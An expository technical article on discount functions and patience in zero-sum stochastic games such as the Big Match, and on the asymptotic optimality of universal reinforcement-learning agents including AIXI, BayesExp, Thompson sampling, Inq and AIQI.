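As γ approaches 1, p tends to 0 and the limiting policy never commits. An opponent who always guesses "continue" then keeps the player's payoff at 0 at every step. The limit of the optimal values is 1/2, but the limiting policy guarantees only 0.

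As γ approaches 1, the chance of committing at any one step goes to zero, but the horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps grows fast enough to offset this. A player who follows the optimal policy for a γ near 1 commits within that horizon with a probability of about 63 per cent, whereas a player who follows the limiting policy never commits.

A fixed positive p does not work either. A player who keeps p = 1/101 will eventually commit, and if the opponent always guesses "commit", the player then receives 0 for ever. At γ = 0.9999, the player's value against this opponent is only about 0.01.

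Letting p depend on the step number does not help. The opponent can guess "commit" until the probability that the player commits later is close to 0, and then switch to guessing "continue". If the player commits before the switch, the reward is 0 for ever. Otherwise the player almost certainly never commits, and earns 0 at every step after the switch.

### Playing by the score

In 1968 David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found strategies that secure nearly 1/2 without knowing γ. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives one of them with a short proof. The player chooses a whole number M and keeps track of the score m, the number of steps won so far minus the number lost. At each step, the player commits with probability

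1/(m + M + 1)²

With M = 9, this probability is 1 per cent at the start, 0.25 per cent when the player is 10 ahead and 4 per cent when the player is 5 behind. A player who is 9 behind is certain to commit.

If the opponent always guesses "continue", the score falls, and by the tenth step the player has committed against a wrong guess and earns 1 for ever. If the opponent always guesses "commit", the score rises and the probability of committing shrinks so quickly that the player has a 90 per cent chance of never committing, in which case the player wins every step.

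The proof has two parts. While the game is still going on, the score never falls below −M, so the player has won about half of the steps. It is therefore enough to count an undecided game as 1/2 and show that the expected outcome is never below M/(2(M + 1)), which is 0.45 for M = 9. The proof uses the fact that a change in the score has the same effect as restarting with a different M:

- If the opponent guesses "continue", the player commits and gets 1 with probability 0.01. Otherwise the game goes on as if M were 8, with a guarantee of 0.444. The expected outcome is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.444 = 0.45.
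- If the opponent guesses "commit", the player commits and gets 0 with probability 0.01. Otherwise the game goes on as if M were 10, with a guarantee of 0.4545. The expected outcome is 0.99 × 0.4545 = 0.45.

Neither guess lowers the guarantee, and the same calculation works for every M. Over T steps, the player's average reward is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T)

A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 but takes longer to pay off.

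This also gives a guarantee for discounted rewards because, as Neyman (2026) notes in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, any weighting in which later steps never count for more than earlier ones is a mixture of plain averages over the first n steps. When the weights are powers of γ, the last term becomes M(1−γ)/2. With M = 9, the same strategy secures the player at least 0.4455 at every γ from 0.999 upwards.

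When γ is known, the player can ignore the score. After a hundred steps without a commitment, the game ahead is the same as it was at the start, so the optimal policy is to commit with the same probability at every step. But a player who doesn't know γ needs a strategy that does well at many discount factors at once. Neyman explains that such a strategy may need to use the past to balance its performance across them.

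Hansen and colleagues show that a player with a clock and two memory states can secure nearly the full value without remembering the whole score. A strategy that uses only the clock or only a finite memory guarantees nothing above the lowest reward.

The difficulty also depends on the opponent's ability to change the guesses over time. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025) studies opponents who must keep the same probabilities throughout, as in robust MDPs where nature chooses the transition probabilities once. The player can then toss a coin at the first step, commit on heads, and continue for ever on tails. If the opponent guesses "commit" with probability q, the expected payoff per step is 1 − q after heads and q after tails, so the average is 1/2 at every γ. But Grand-Clément and Vieille also construct a game with no such simple solution, in which the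 player must react to the opponent's past actions even though the opponent's probabilities never change.

### From the Big Match to all finite games

In 1976 Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved that the optimal discounted values converge as γ approaches 1 in every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. They also showed that near γ = 1 the value is a power series in some fractional power of 1−γ. Unlike in a finite MDP, the values need not be ratios of polynomials in γ. For example, Renault gives a game with a single undecided state whose value is 1/(1 + √(1−γ)).

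Their theorem gives the approximate value of the game at high γ for players who know γ, but leaves open whether they can secure that amount without knowing it. In 1981 Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that they can. Every game of this kind has a *uniform value* v, meaning that for any permitted loss ε, the player has a single strategy that secures at least v − ε at all γ close enough to 1 and over all sufficiently long finite horizons. The opponent has a single strategy that holds the player to at most v + ε under the same conditions.

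Their strategy generalises playing by the score. At each step, the player uses the optimal policy for a provisional discount factor, which rises after high rewards and falls after low ones. In the Big Match, a player who is losing therefore becomes less patient and commits more readily. The proof uses Bewley and Kohlberg's series to show that these adjustments do not change the optimal values too much in total.

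The corresponding question for games that are not zero-sum is whether there is always a set of strategies such that no player can gain much by deviating at any sufficiently long horizon. Neyman lists this as open for three or more players.

The uniform guarantee also depends on how one averages rewards over time. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, considers averages over an infinite horizon that stay the same when the rewards are shifted by one step. Such an average can put all its weight on time windows that grow longer and rarer. In a finite MDP, a stationary Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every such average. For the Big Match, Neyman constructs an average under which the player cannot guarantee any positive amount and the opponent cannot hold the player below 1/2, so the game has no value.

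This can happen with the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy. Between windows, the opponent can safely guess "commit" and let the player build up a huge lead. The player then hardly ever commits during the next window, when the opponent guesses "continue" and the rewards count.

With infinitely many actions, even the optimal discounted values may fail to converge. Renault describes a game with one state that pays 0 and another that pays 1. In the state that pays 0, the player chooses a number α, moves to the better state with probability α, and gets stuck at 0 for ever with probability α². In the state that pays 1, the opponent makes the same kind of choice, moving the game to the state that pays 0 but risking getting stuck at 1. The player's best α would be close to √(1−γ), but the rules allow only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, while the opponent may choose any number up to 1/2. When 1−γ takes the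 values 1/16, 1/256, 1/4,096, …, the player can always choose √(1−γ), and the value of the game tends to 1/2. When 1−γ takes the values 1/64, 1/1,024, 1/16,384, …, √(1−γ) is always midway between two allowed numbers on a logarithmic scale, and the value is eventually no higher than about 4/9.

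## A planning horizon that grows with age

Since no single γ is patient enough for every problem, Hutter proposes to replace the powers of γ with weights that shrink more slowly. The reward at step k, counted from the start of the agent's life, gets the weight

w(k) = 1/(k(k+1))

Any such sequence of weights is a discount function. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early statement of the idea, objects to exponential discounting because it introduces an arbitrary time scale. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) considers nearly the same weights, 1/k², because it seeks a single measure of machine intelligence with no free parameter.

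Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k. Those from step 2k onwards add up to 1/(2k), so the next k steps hold half of the remaining weight. The agent therefore looks about 1,000 steps ahead at age 1,000 and a million steps ahead at age a million. The other half of the weight is spread over a very long future. At age 1,000, covering 99 per cent of the remaining weight takes 99,000 steps, compared with about 6,600 for geometric weights (powers of γ) that also have half their weight in the next 1,000 steps.

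At age k, the next step's weight is k/(k+2) times the current step's weight. This ratio is 0.9 at age 18, 0.99 at age 198 and 0.999 at age 1,998. A stream of 1 per step forever is better than a lump sum now if the lump sum is smaller than k + 1, so the agent takes a lump sum of 10 before age 9 and refuses it after age 9. Hutter calls k + 1, the remaining weight divided by the current weight, the quasi-horizon. For geometric weights, the quasi-horizon is 1/(1−γ) at every age.

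The table gives the number of steps that hold half of the remaining weight under several discount functions.

| Discount function | Weight of step k | At age 1,000 | At age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | 1 up to step 2,000,000, then 0 | 999,500 | 500,000 |
| Geometric | 0.99^k | 69 | 69 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√k)/√k | 44 | 1,387 |
| Power | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Slower power | k^(−1.5) | 3,000 | 3 million |
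| Near-harmonic | 1/(k · ln² k) | 1 million | 1 trillion |

### Keeping to a plan

Each weight in the table applies to a fixed time step, so step 1,000 has the same weight whether the agent is planning at step 1 or at step 999. Economists and psychologists more often assign weights to delays, so a reward ten days away always has the same weight. Weighting by delay can make an agent reverse its plans.

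Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. The hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + 0.2d), for a delay of d days, reproduces this pattern:

| Time of the comparison | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before | 14.29 | 15.28 |
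| 5 days before | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| On the day | 100.00 | 91.67 |

With Hutter's weights, $100 at step 30 is worth 0.1075 and $110 at step 31 is worth 0.1109. The agent assigns these same values at step 1 and at step 30, so it plans to wait for the $110 and does wait. It never changes its mind about a given pair of dates, but it would take $100 at step 1 over $110 at step 2, because waiting a step for the extra $10 is worthwhile only after step 20.

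Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent that may use a new list of weights at every step is *time-consistent*, meaning that it keeps to its plans in every environment, if and only if the list it uses at each step k is a positive multiple of the list it used at step 1, for all dates from k onwards. The condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best. It is also necessary. Suppose the agent can have one reward at one date or another reward at a later date, with the amounts chosen so that it is indifferent at step 1. If it is consistent, it must still be indifferent at step k, so the weights for those two dates must have the same ratio as at step 1.

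The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on delay, a consistent agent's weights must be powers of a single γ. The list of weights used at step 2 is the list used at step 1 shifted by one place, and the agent is consistent only if the shifted list is a constant multiple of the original. Each weight is then the same multiple, γ, of the one before it.

The horizon can therefore grow without causing reversals only if one fixed list of weights produces the growth. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* discusses a simpler agent that looks ahead by a fixed multiple of its age and counts all rewards within that window equally. In the waiting problem this agent never stops, like the one that always plans two steps ahead. Raising γ on a schedule also causes reversals. An agent with γ = 0.9 plans to take a reward of 1 at some later date rather than 1.05 one step after it,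 but if its γ has risen to 0.99 by then, it waits for the 1.05. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents of this kind and compares them to a young person who knows their discounting will change in middle age.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, simulated such reversals. An agent that knew its environment could take a reward of 4 at any step, or give it up for six steps in a row to earn 1,000. Over 200 steps the best total was 33,000. Agents with geometric weights never reversed a plan. At one setting, an agent with hyperbolic weights planned at every step to take 4 now and start working towards the 1,000 at the next step. It reversed this plan 200 times and earned 792. (The settings are puzzling. The agents became more far-sighted as the hyperbolic parameter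 rose, although the stated formula implies the opposite.)

An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for the change. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take 4 at once, or take 1 and choose at the next step between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. At step 1 its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the three possible outcomes are worth 8, 5 and 9, and it prefers the last. But at step 2 its weights for the remaining steps are 3 and 1, so it will take the immediate 3 and end up with the outcome worth 5. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at step 1, because 8 is more than 5.

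This reasoning treats the decision at each step as the move of a separate player in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own move. There may be several equilibria with different rewards, which they consider another reason to use consistent weights. They also show that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, do little harm, because the loss, judged by the weights at step 1, is at most about the sum of the differences between successive lists of weights.

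### Average reward so far and value still to come

With date-based weights one can ask how an agent's prospects late in life compare with its record. Hutter compares two quantities:

- the average reward so far, U(m) = (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m
- the value still to come, V(k) = [w(k)rₖ + w(k+1)rₖ₊₁ + …] / [w(k) + w(k+1) + …]

If U(m) and V(k) both converge as m and k grow, they have the same limit. This theorem holds for any bounded sequence of rewards, whether or not an MDP produced it, and for any weights that never increase and have a finite sum. It can fail if the weights are allowed to increase. For example, if the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the odd steps have weight 0, V is always 0 while the average reward tends to 1/2.

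Either quantity may also fail to converge. The table shows what happens for three sequences of rewards. The runs of equal rewards have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, … in the second sequence and 1, 2, 4, 8, … in the third.

| Rewards | Average so far | V with γ = 0.9 | V with 1/(k(k+1)) | V with 1/(k · ln² k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | tends to 1/2 | alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
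| Runs growing by one | tends to 1/2 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
| Runs doubling | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | tends to 1/2 |

The average settles only if runs of good or bad rewards become short compared with the time elapsed. V settles only if they become short compared with the horizon. Which of the two implies the other therefore depends on how fast the quasi-horizon grows:

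- If it grows at least in proportion to age, V settles whenever the average does.
- If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average settles whenever V does.

Power weights meet both conditions, so for them the average converges if and only if V does. Geometric weights meet only the second condition, and near-harmonic weights meet only the first. Hutter also shows that neither condition can be weakened, since for any weights that violate one of them, the corresponding implication fails for some sequence of rewards.

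The theorem compares two scores for the same rewards, but it doesn't show that the agent earns high rewards. If an agent gets a reward of 10 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, its average reward and V both converge to 0, so the two scores agree in the limit.

### The same question as γ approaches 1

Hutter's theorem keeps the discount function fixed as time passes, whereas the patient limit keeps the starting point fixed as γ rises. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the normalised value from the first step is 1/(1+γ), which is 0.526 at γ = 0.9, 0.503 at 0.99 and 0.5003 at 0.999. This value tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1, but if γ stays at 0.9, the value alternates for ever as the agent ages.

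G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved the general result in 1914. For any bounded sequence, the average settles as the number of steps grows if and only if the normalised discounted value settles as γ approaches 1, and the two limits are equal. *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (Oliu Barton and Vigeral, 2010) gives a fuller statement that also covers sequences whose averages do not settle. The range over which the discounted value keeps swinging always lies within the range over which the average does. With the doubling runs, the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, while the discounted value keeps swinging only between about 0.497 and 0.503.

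Hardy and Littlewood's theorem applies to one given sequence, whereas an agent may choose a different plan for each horizon or each γ. Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin dealt with this in 1992 for deterministic problems by comparing the best average over T steps with the best normalised discounted value, from each starting state. If either converges uniformly, so does the other, to the same limit. "Uniformly" means that for any permitted error, a single T or a single γ is large enough for all states. With finitely many states, convergence is always uniform.

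With infinitely many states, convergence may not be uniform, and the two limits can then differ. Suppose an agent can wait as long as it likes, and if it stops after n steps, it gets 1 per step for the next n steps and then 0 for ever. Over T steps, it should wait for half the time and collect for the other half, for an average of 1/2. With discounting, waiting n steps is worth γⁿ − γ²ⁿ, which is never more than 1/4. The agent gets close to this by waiting about 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. From the same starting state, the best average therefore tends to 1/2 and the best discounted value to 1/4. Convergence is not uniform because, however large T is, there are states with T payments still to come. The best average from such a state is 1 over T steps but tends to 0 as the number of steps grows.

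In *One simple remark concerning the uniform value*, Khlopin (2018) describes a version of the theorem for two-player zero-sum games. Khlopin uses it to prove a counterpart for strategies that must do well at all long horizons at once, like those for the Big Match.

*General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (2013) considers all weightings that spread out over time, meaning that the total size of the changes between successive normalised weights shrinks to zero. For weights that never increase, this total equals the first normalised weight, which is 1/T for an average over T steps, 1−γ for geometric weights and 1/(k+1) for Hutter's weights at age k. Hutter's weights therefore spread out as the agent ages, just as geometric weights do as γ approaches one, but geometric weights with a fixed γ do not spread out with age. If the agent has no choices and the averages converge uniformly, all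 weightings that spread out lead to the same limit. The paper leaves open whether this also holds when the agent has choices.

### A starting date instead of a time scale

With geometric weights, the agent's choices depend on the unit of time to which γ applies, but not on when the counting starts. A γ of 0.99 per minute and a γ of 0.99 per hour describe very different agents. With the weights 1/k², the starting date matters and the unit of time hardly does. Switching from hours to minutes multiplies all but the earliest weights by almost the same number, which hardly affects any choice. Moving step 1 changes the ratios between the weights, so it can change what the agent does.

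For example, suppose the waiting problem begins when the agent has already reached a certain age, and stopping at its jth step pays (j − 1)/j. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the best plans are:

| Age when the problem begins | Best step to stop | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 0.957 |
| 1,000,000 | 708 | 0.9986 |

Two agents with the same weights and knowledge thus act differently only because one has been running longer. It is also not obvious when a program's life begins. Its first step could be the first after installation or the first after the latest restart.

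This dependence on age makes planning harder. Hutter notes in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that with non-geometric weights the optimal policy is in general not stationary, even in an MDP. The best action in a state can depend on the agent's age, so a planner has to treat the same state at two ages as different states, which makes a finite problem infinite. In the simulations by Lamont and colleagues, the planner needed ten times as many samples with power weights as with the others, partly because the weights become tiny as the agent ages.

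The exponent is another free choice. Weights of k^(−1.5) give a horizon three times as long as Hutter's at every age. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter is "uncomfortable with such a limitation in the horizon" and prefers the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. This gives some very distant dates a lot of weight, because a number like 2^(2^16) has a short description. But K is not computable, and Hutter's equality theorem does not cover these weights because they sometimes increase with k.

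Still, the effect of a badly chosen starting date shrinks over time, unlike that of a badly chosen γ. Starting the count at 1,000 instead of 1 makes the first horizon 1,000 times as long, but after a million steps the horizons differ by only 0.1 per cent. On the 21-state staircase, where even γ = 0.99999 is too low, an agent with Hutter's weights starts climbing after roughly a million steps. A growing horizon also gives an agent time to explore an unfamiliar environment.

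An agent whose planning horizon grows with age is most short-sighted at the start, when it knows least. At age 1, half of the total weight is on the first reward, and a bad choice then may be irreversible. The designer can avoid this by starting the age count at a million, but that means choosing how far ahead the agent looks at first, which is again a choice of time scale.

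## Learning to act well in any computable environment

An agent that does not know its environment has to give up some reward to learn about it, and its discount function limits how much it is willing to give up. The simplest example is a bandit, a repeated choice among slot machines with unknown payoffs. Suppose machine A always pays 0.5, and machine B pays 1 with a fixed probability p and 0 otherwise. The player thinks p is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4.

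A Bayes-optimal player updates these odds after every pull and maximises expected discounted reward. The player starts with B and switches to A once B's losses outnumber its wins by some margin k. Playing A reveals nothing about B, so the player's beliefs stop changing and the switch is permanent. If B really pays with probability 0.6, the chance that its losses ever lead by k is (2/3)^k.

| γ | Lead in losses at which the player quits B | Chance of quitting B when it is the better machine |
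|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 8.8% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1.2% |

A player who quits the better machine loses an average of 0.1 per pull for ever. Hutter points out that a Bayes-optimal player can get stuck in this way at any γ below 1, although the problem shrinks as γ approaches 1. A player who sees B six losses behind gives it only an 8 per cent chance of being the better machine, which is too low to justify another pull at γ = 0.99.

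Kelly (1981), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, considered machines that each pay 1 or 0, with payoff probabilities drawn independently from one distribution that meets a mild regularity condition. Kelly found that as γ approaches 1, the optimal policy tends to the *rule of least failures*, which picks the machine with the fewest failures and breaks ties by picking one with the most successes. The rule therefore picks an untried machine over one with 50 successes and one failure.

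The rule makes sense if some machines might almost never fail, because a very patient player mainly wants to find one of those. Fifty wins raise the odds that a machine is nearly perfect by only a limited factor. A nearly perfect machine is so unlikely to lose that one loss outweighs the fifty wins when γ is close enough to 1.

But a player who follows the limiting rule never settles on one machine, because the rule keeps the number of failures on each machine roughly equal. If two machines pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the player pulls them in the ratio 2.5 to 2 and earns about 0.556 per pull for ever, instead of the 0.6 available from the better machine. As in the waiting problem, the optimal policies approach a policy that does worse than they do.

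### Three forms of asymptotic optimality

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is the Bayes-optimal player for all computable environments at once, with larger prior weights on those that have shorter programs.

Does such an agent eventually act as well as one that knew its environment from the start? Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, make the question precise by comparing two normalised values at each step. One is the best value attainable in the true environment from the history so far, and the other is the value of the agent's own policy from there. An asymptotically optimal agent closes the gap between them in every environment of a given class. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out several forms of this requirement:

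| Form | What must happen as time passes |
|---|---|
| Strong | The gap tends to 0 with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected gap tends to 0 |
| Weak | The average of the gap over all steps so far tends to 0 with probability 1 |

Strong optimality implies the other two. Suppose an agent's gap is 1/2 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at every other step. Its average gap is about 0.005 over the first 1,024 steps and tends to 0, so the agent is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because the gap itself keeps returning to 1/2.

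Optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality. Suppose that at each step 2^k an agent has a 1/k chance of entering a bad patch, independently of earlier patches. The patch lasts until step 2^(k+1), with a gap of 1/2 throughout. The chance of being in a bad patch tends to 0, so the agent is optimal in mean. But bad patches keep occurring, and each one takes up half of all the steps up to its end, so the average gap at that point is at least 1/4.

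All three forms start from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that walks into a trap at step 1 can still satisfy them.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and the argument, as Leike presents it, rules out all three forms of optimality. In one environment, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other leads through a row of unrewarded steps as long as AIXI's horizon. To explore the row, AIXI must give up nearly all the reward it could get within its horizon. AIXI's predictions of its own rewards become accurate over time, so it eventually foresees this loss and takes the 1/2 from then on. In a second environment, the other action starts to give a reward of 1 after AIXI's last exploration. AIXI cannot distinguish this environment from the first, so it keeps taking the 1/2 and stays 1/2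 below the best value forever.

### How long an agent must explore

Lattimore and Hutter use a similar construction to prove that, under any computable discount function, no agent that does not randomise is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent chooses at each step between "up", which pays 1/2, and "down", which pays 0. The next 29 steps hold a quarter of the discount weight. Whenever the agent is about to take "down" 29 times in a row, its value is therefore at most 0.37, although 0.5 is attainable. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some step T it never does so again.

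Now suppose that, after step T, 29 "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same rewards as before and its value is at most 1/2. Taking "down" at every step would be worth about 0.75, since the agent would forgo reward for 29 steps and then receive 1 at every later step. The gap therefore stays at about 1/4 or more.

To rule out a hidden reward of this kind, an agent has to explore for a whole effective horizon, and it has to do so repeatedly because the reward may become available at any later time. An agent that explores this way without randomising cannot be strongly optimal, but it can be weakly optimal if exploration takes up a vanishing fraction of its lifetime.

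Whether each exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's life depends on the discount function. An exploration lasts for one horizon, the number of steps that hold half of the remaining weight. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is always 69 steps, which is 7 per cent of the agent's life so far at age 1,000 and 0.007 per cent at age one million. With Hutter's weights, 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon equals the agent's age, so an exploration that begins at step 1,000 lasts until step 2,000, and one that begins at step one million lasts until step two million. Exploring less often does not shrink this share, because each exploration still fills half of the agent's life up to the moment it ends.

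Lattimore and Hutter prove that under these weights no agent of this kind is even weakly optimal. In their example, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. If the agent takes "down" from step t to step 2t, its average gap at step 2t is at least 1/64. A weakly optimal agent can therefore make only finitely many such explorations. Suppose that after the last of them, one more would unlock a reward of 1. Pursuing this reward has a value of at least 5/8, because half of the weight falls on steps with reward 1/4 and half on steps with reward 1. The agent never pursues it, so its value is at most 1/2.

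Requiring the agent to be computable creates a separate obstacle. If a program computes the agent's policy, an environment can run the same program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent is about to take. The agent then gets 0 at every step, although any other action would have given it 1. Therefore, no deterministic computable agent is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments, whatever its discount function.

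Lattimore and Hutter do not think this is fatal in practice, because the counterexample is a single environment built to defeat the agent and about as complex as the agent. They add that if the environment is also a learning agent, the two could enter an arms race of growing complexity.

### Exploring in bursts

Under geometric discounting, a weakly optimal agent exists for all deterministic computable environments, although no computer could run it. For an agent with two actions, Lattimore and Hutter construct it as follows:

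1. The agent goes through a list of all the environments in the class and takes as its model the first one that fits everything it has observed.
2. At step k, with probability 1/k, it begins a burst of exploration that lasts log k steps, and it tosses a coin for each action in the burst.
3. At all other times it follows the optimal policy for its model.

The coin tosses are not essential, because a suitable random sequence that the designer fixes in advance can replace them.

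The agent changes its model only finitely often, because the true environment is on its list and it never returns to an environment that its observations have contradicted. Suppose the final model kept leading to bad decisions. At each bad moment, a run of h + 1 correct actions would contradict the model, where h depends on γ and on the size of the gap. Infinitely many bursts would begin at such moments. Once bursts are long enough, each has the same chance, 2^(−h−1), of producing the correct run, so one would eventually contradict the final model. The final model therefore cannot keep leading to bad decisions.

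The bursts take up only about 95 of the first million steps if the logarithm is natural, but the agent learns from them extremely slowly. At γ = 0.9, the next 22 steps carry 90 per cent of the discount weight. With h = 22, a burst has about one chance in eight million of hitting on the correct run, and the first million steps contain only about 14 bursts.

The agent BayesExp, which grew out of Lattimore's 2013 thesis, follows the Bayes-optimal policy until the amount it expects to learn by exploring exceeds a threshold, and then explores for an effective horizon. This threshold shrinks over time. BayesExp is weakly optimal in both stochastic and deterministic environments, provided its horizon grows more slowly than its age. The same thesis proves that if the horizon does not grow more slowly than age, no deterministic agent is weakly optimal across all computable environments.

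Geometric weights meet BayesExp's condition, and so do the subgeometric weights e^(−√k)/√k. With these subgeometric weights, an agent at age one million has a horizon of about 0.14 per cent of its age.

### Agents that randomise

*Thompson sampling* is a simpler way to explore. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that this agent is optimal in mean in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, under any discount function, even the weights 1/(k(k+1)).

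The intuition is clearest in a deterministic environment. If the agent draws an environment that overstates the attainable reward, it gets less than it expected and discards that environment. If it draws one that understates the reward, it may learn nothing. But the true environment keeps a positive probability, so the agent eventually draws it, or one much like it, and finds higher rewards than the pessimistic environment predicted.

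Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to a plan. In Leike's example, the agent can receive a reward of 1/2 per step or take two steps without reward to look for a larger reward that is not there. It samples environments that contain the larger reward ever more rarely, but infinitely often. Each time, it continues after the first step without reward when turning back would be better, and its value at that point is below the optimum by at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 at γ = 0.9. Leike leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal.

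Optimality in mean is also a less useful guarantee with Hutter's weights. It implies that regret per step tends to 0 if the horizon grows more slowly than age and the agent can recover from its mistakes. With Hutter's weights, the horizon grows in proportion to age, and regret per step may not tend to 0 because the agent may repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

Exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal can sacrifice a lot of reward. Leike compares Thompson sampling with the Bayes-optimal policy on a bandit in which one machine is known to pay slightly less than 1, one of n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the known machine pays 0.999 and n is 1,000. At γ = 0.99 the Bayes-optimal player stays with the known machine and loses 0.001 per pull for ever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the other machines before it finds the best one, and loses about 500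 in total. The Bayes-optimal player's losses take about 500,000 pulls to reach the same total.

#### Inq and the 2011 impossibility result

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. The paper assumes that the agent's horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting.

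At each step, Inq considers an *expedition* of every length m, which is the m-step plan from which it expects to learn the most about which environment it is in. It takes an expedition's next action with probability proportional to the expected information, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m+1)). If it selects no expedition, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

Inq can continue an expedition from an earlier step, but it never commits to finishing one. For a five-step expedition, the probability is at most 1/150 at each step, so the chance of choosing all five steps this way is at most one in 76 billion. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent that committed to long expeditions would have a large gap infinitely often.

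Inq's prior contains finite uncertainty, so Inq can gain only a finite amount of information, and the total probability of exploring tends to 0. Even so, Inq learns to predict the results of any plan over any fixed number of steps.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does not apply to Inq, because it covers only policies that specify a single action for each history. Inq's class of environments is larger than theirs, and both results cover geometric discounting, so the randomisation must account for the difference. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t keeps exploring for ever, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. But the value of a policy is an average over its future coin tosses, so the agent's gap reflects only the small probability that it will explore soon. In the example with "up" and "down", the proof relies on a step T after which the agent certainly never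 makes another long run of "downs", and an agent that randomises need not have such a step.

Inq is not computable either, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy, even a randomised one, can be strongly optimal in this class. They suspect that Inq would fail if its horizon kept growing, because it might always have to predict further ahead than it has learned to. They also "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but have no proof.

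Approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling were tested in simulated grids where one cell gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On a 10 × 10 grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. The agents planned only six steps ahead, and Thompson sampling acted at random whenever it sampled an environment in which the rewarding cell was out of reach.

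#### Learning without a model

All of these agents reason about which environment they are in. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, which does not. It is the first such agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments. For each available action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward it will receive over the next H steps directly from the history. It acts at random with a fixed probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction.

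The random actions never become rarer, so the gap need not vanish. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays below any tolerance ε the designer chooses in advance, provided that τ is at most ε(1−γ)/10. For ε = 0.1, AIQI may act at random in at most one step in 1,000 at γ = 0.9, and one in 10,000 at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent must explore less often because the losses from random actions add up over a longer horizon.

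The proof covers geometric weights and others that shrink at least as fast, but not 1/(k(k+1)). It also requires that AIQI's predictor give some weight to the true probabilities of its future rewards. These probabilities depend on AIQI's actions, and therefore on the predictor itself. Kim and Lee can meet this *grain of truth* condition with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it.

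They also built a computable version of AIQI and compared it with an approximation of AIXI on rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a simplified poker game and a small grid. Given the same computing time, AIQI did better on all three because it does not have to plan.

### What a growing horizon changes

If the horizon kept growing, the player who gave up on machine B would eventually try it again. After 11 more losses than wins, the player gives B only about a 1 per cent chance of being the better machine. But the benefit of finding out grows with the horizon, while the expected loss from a test of a given length stays the same, so the test eventually becomes worthwhile.

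The same reasoning applies to every finite ergodic MDP, where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. (A bandit is the case with a single state.) If the horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly optimal in this class. Leike explains Hutter's proof.

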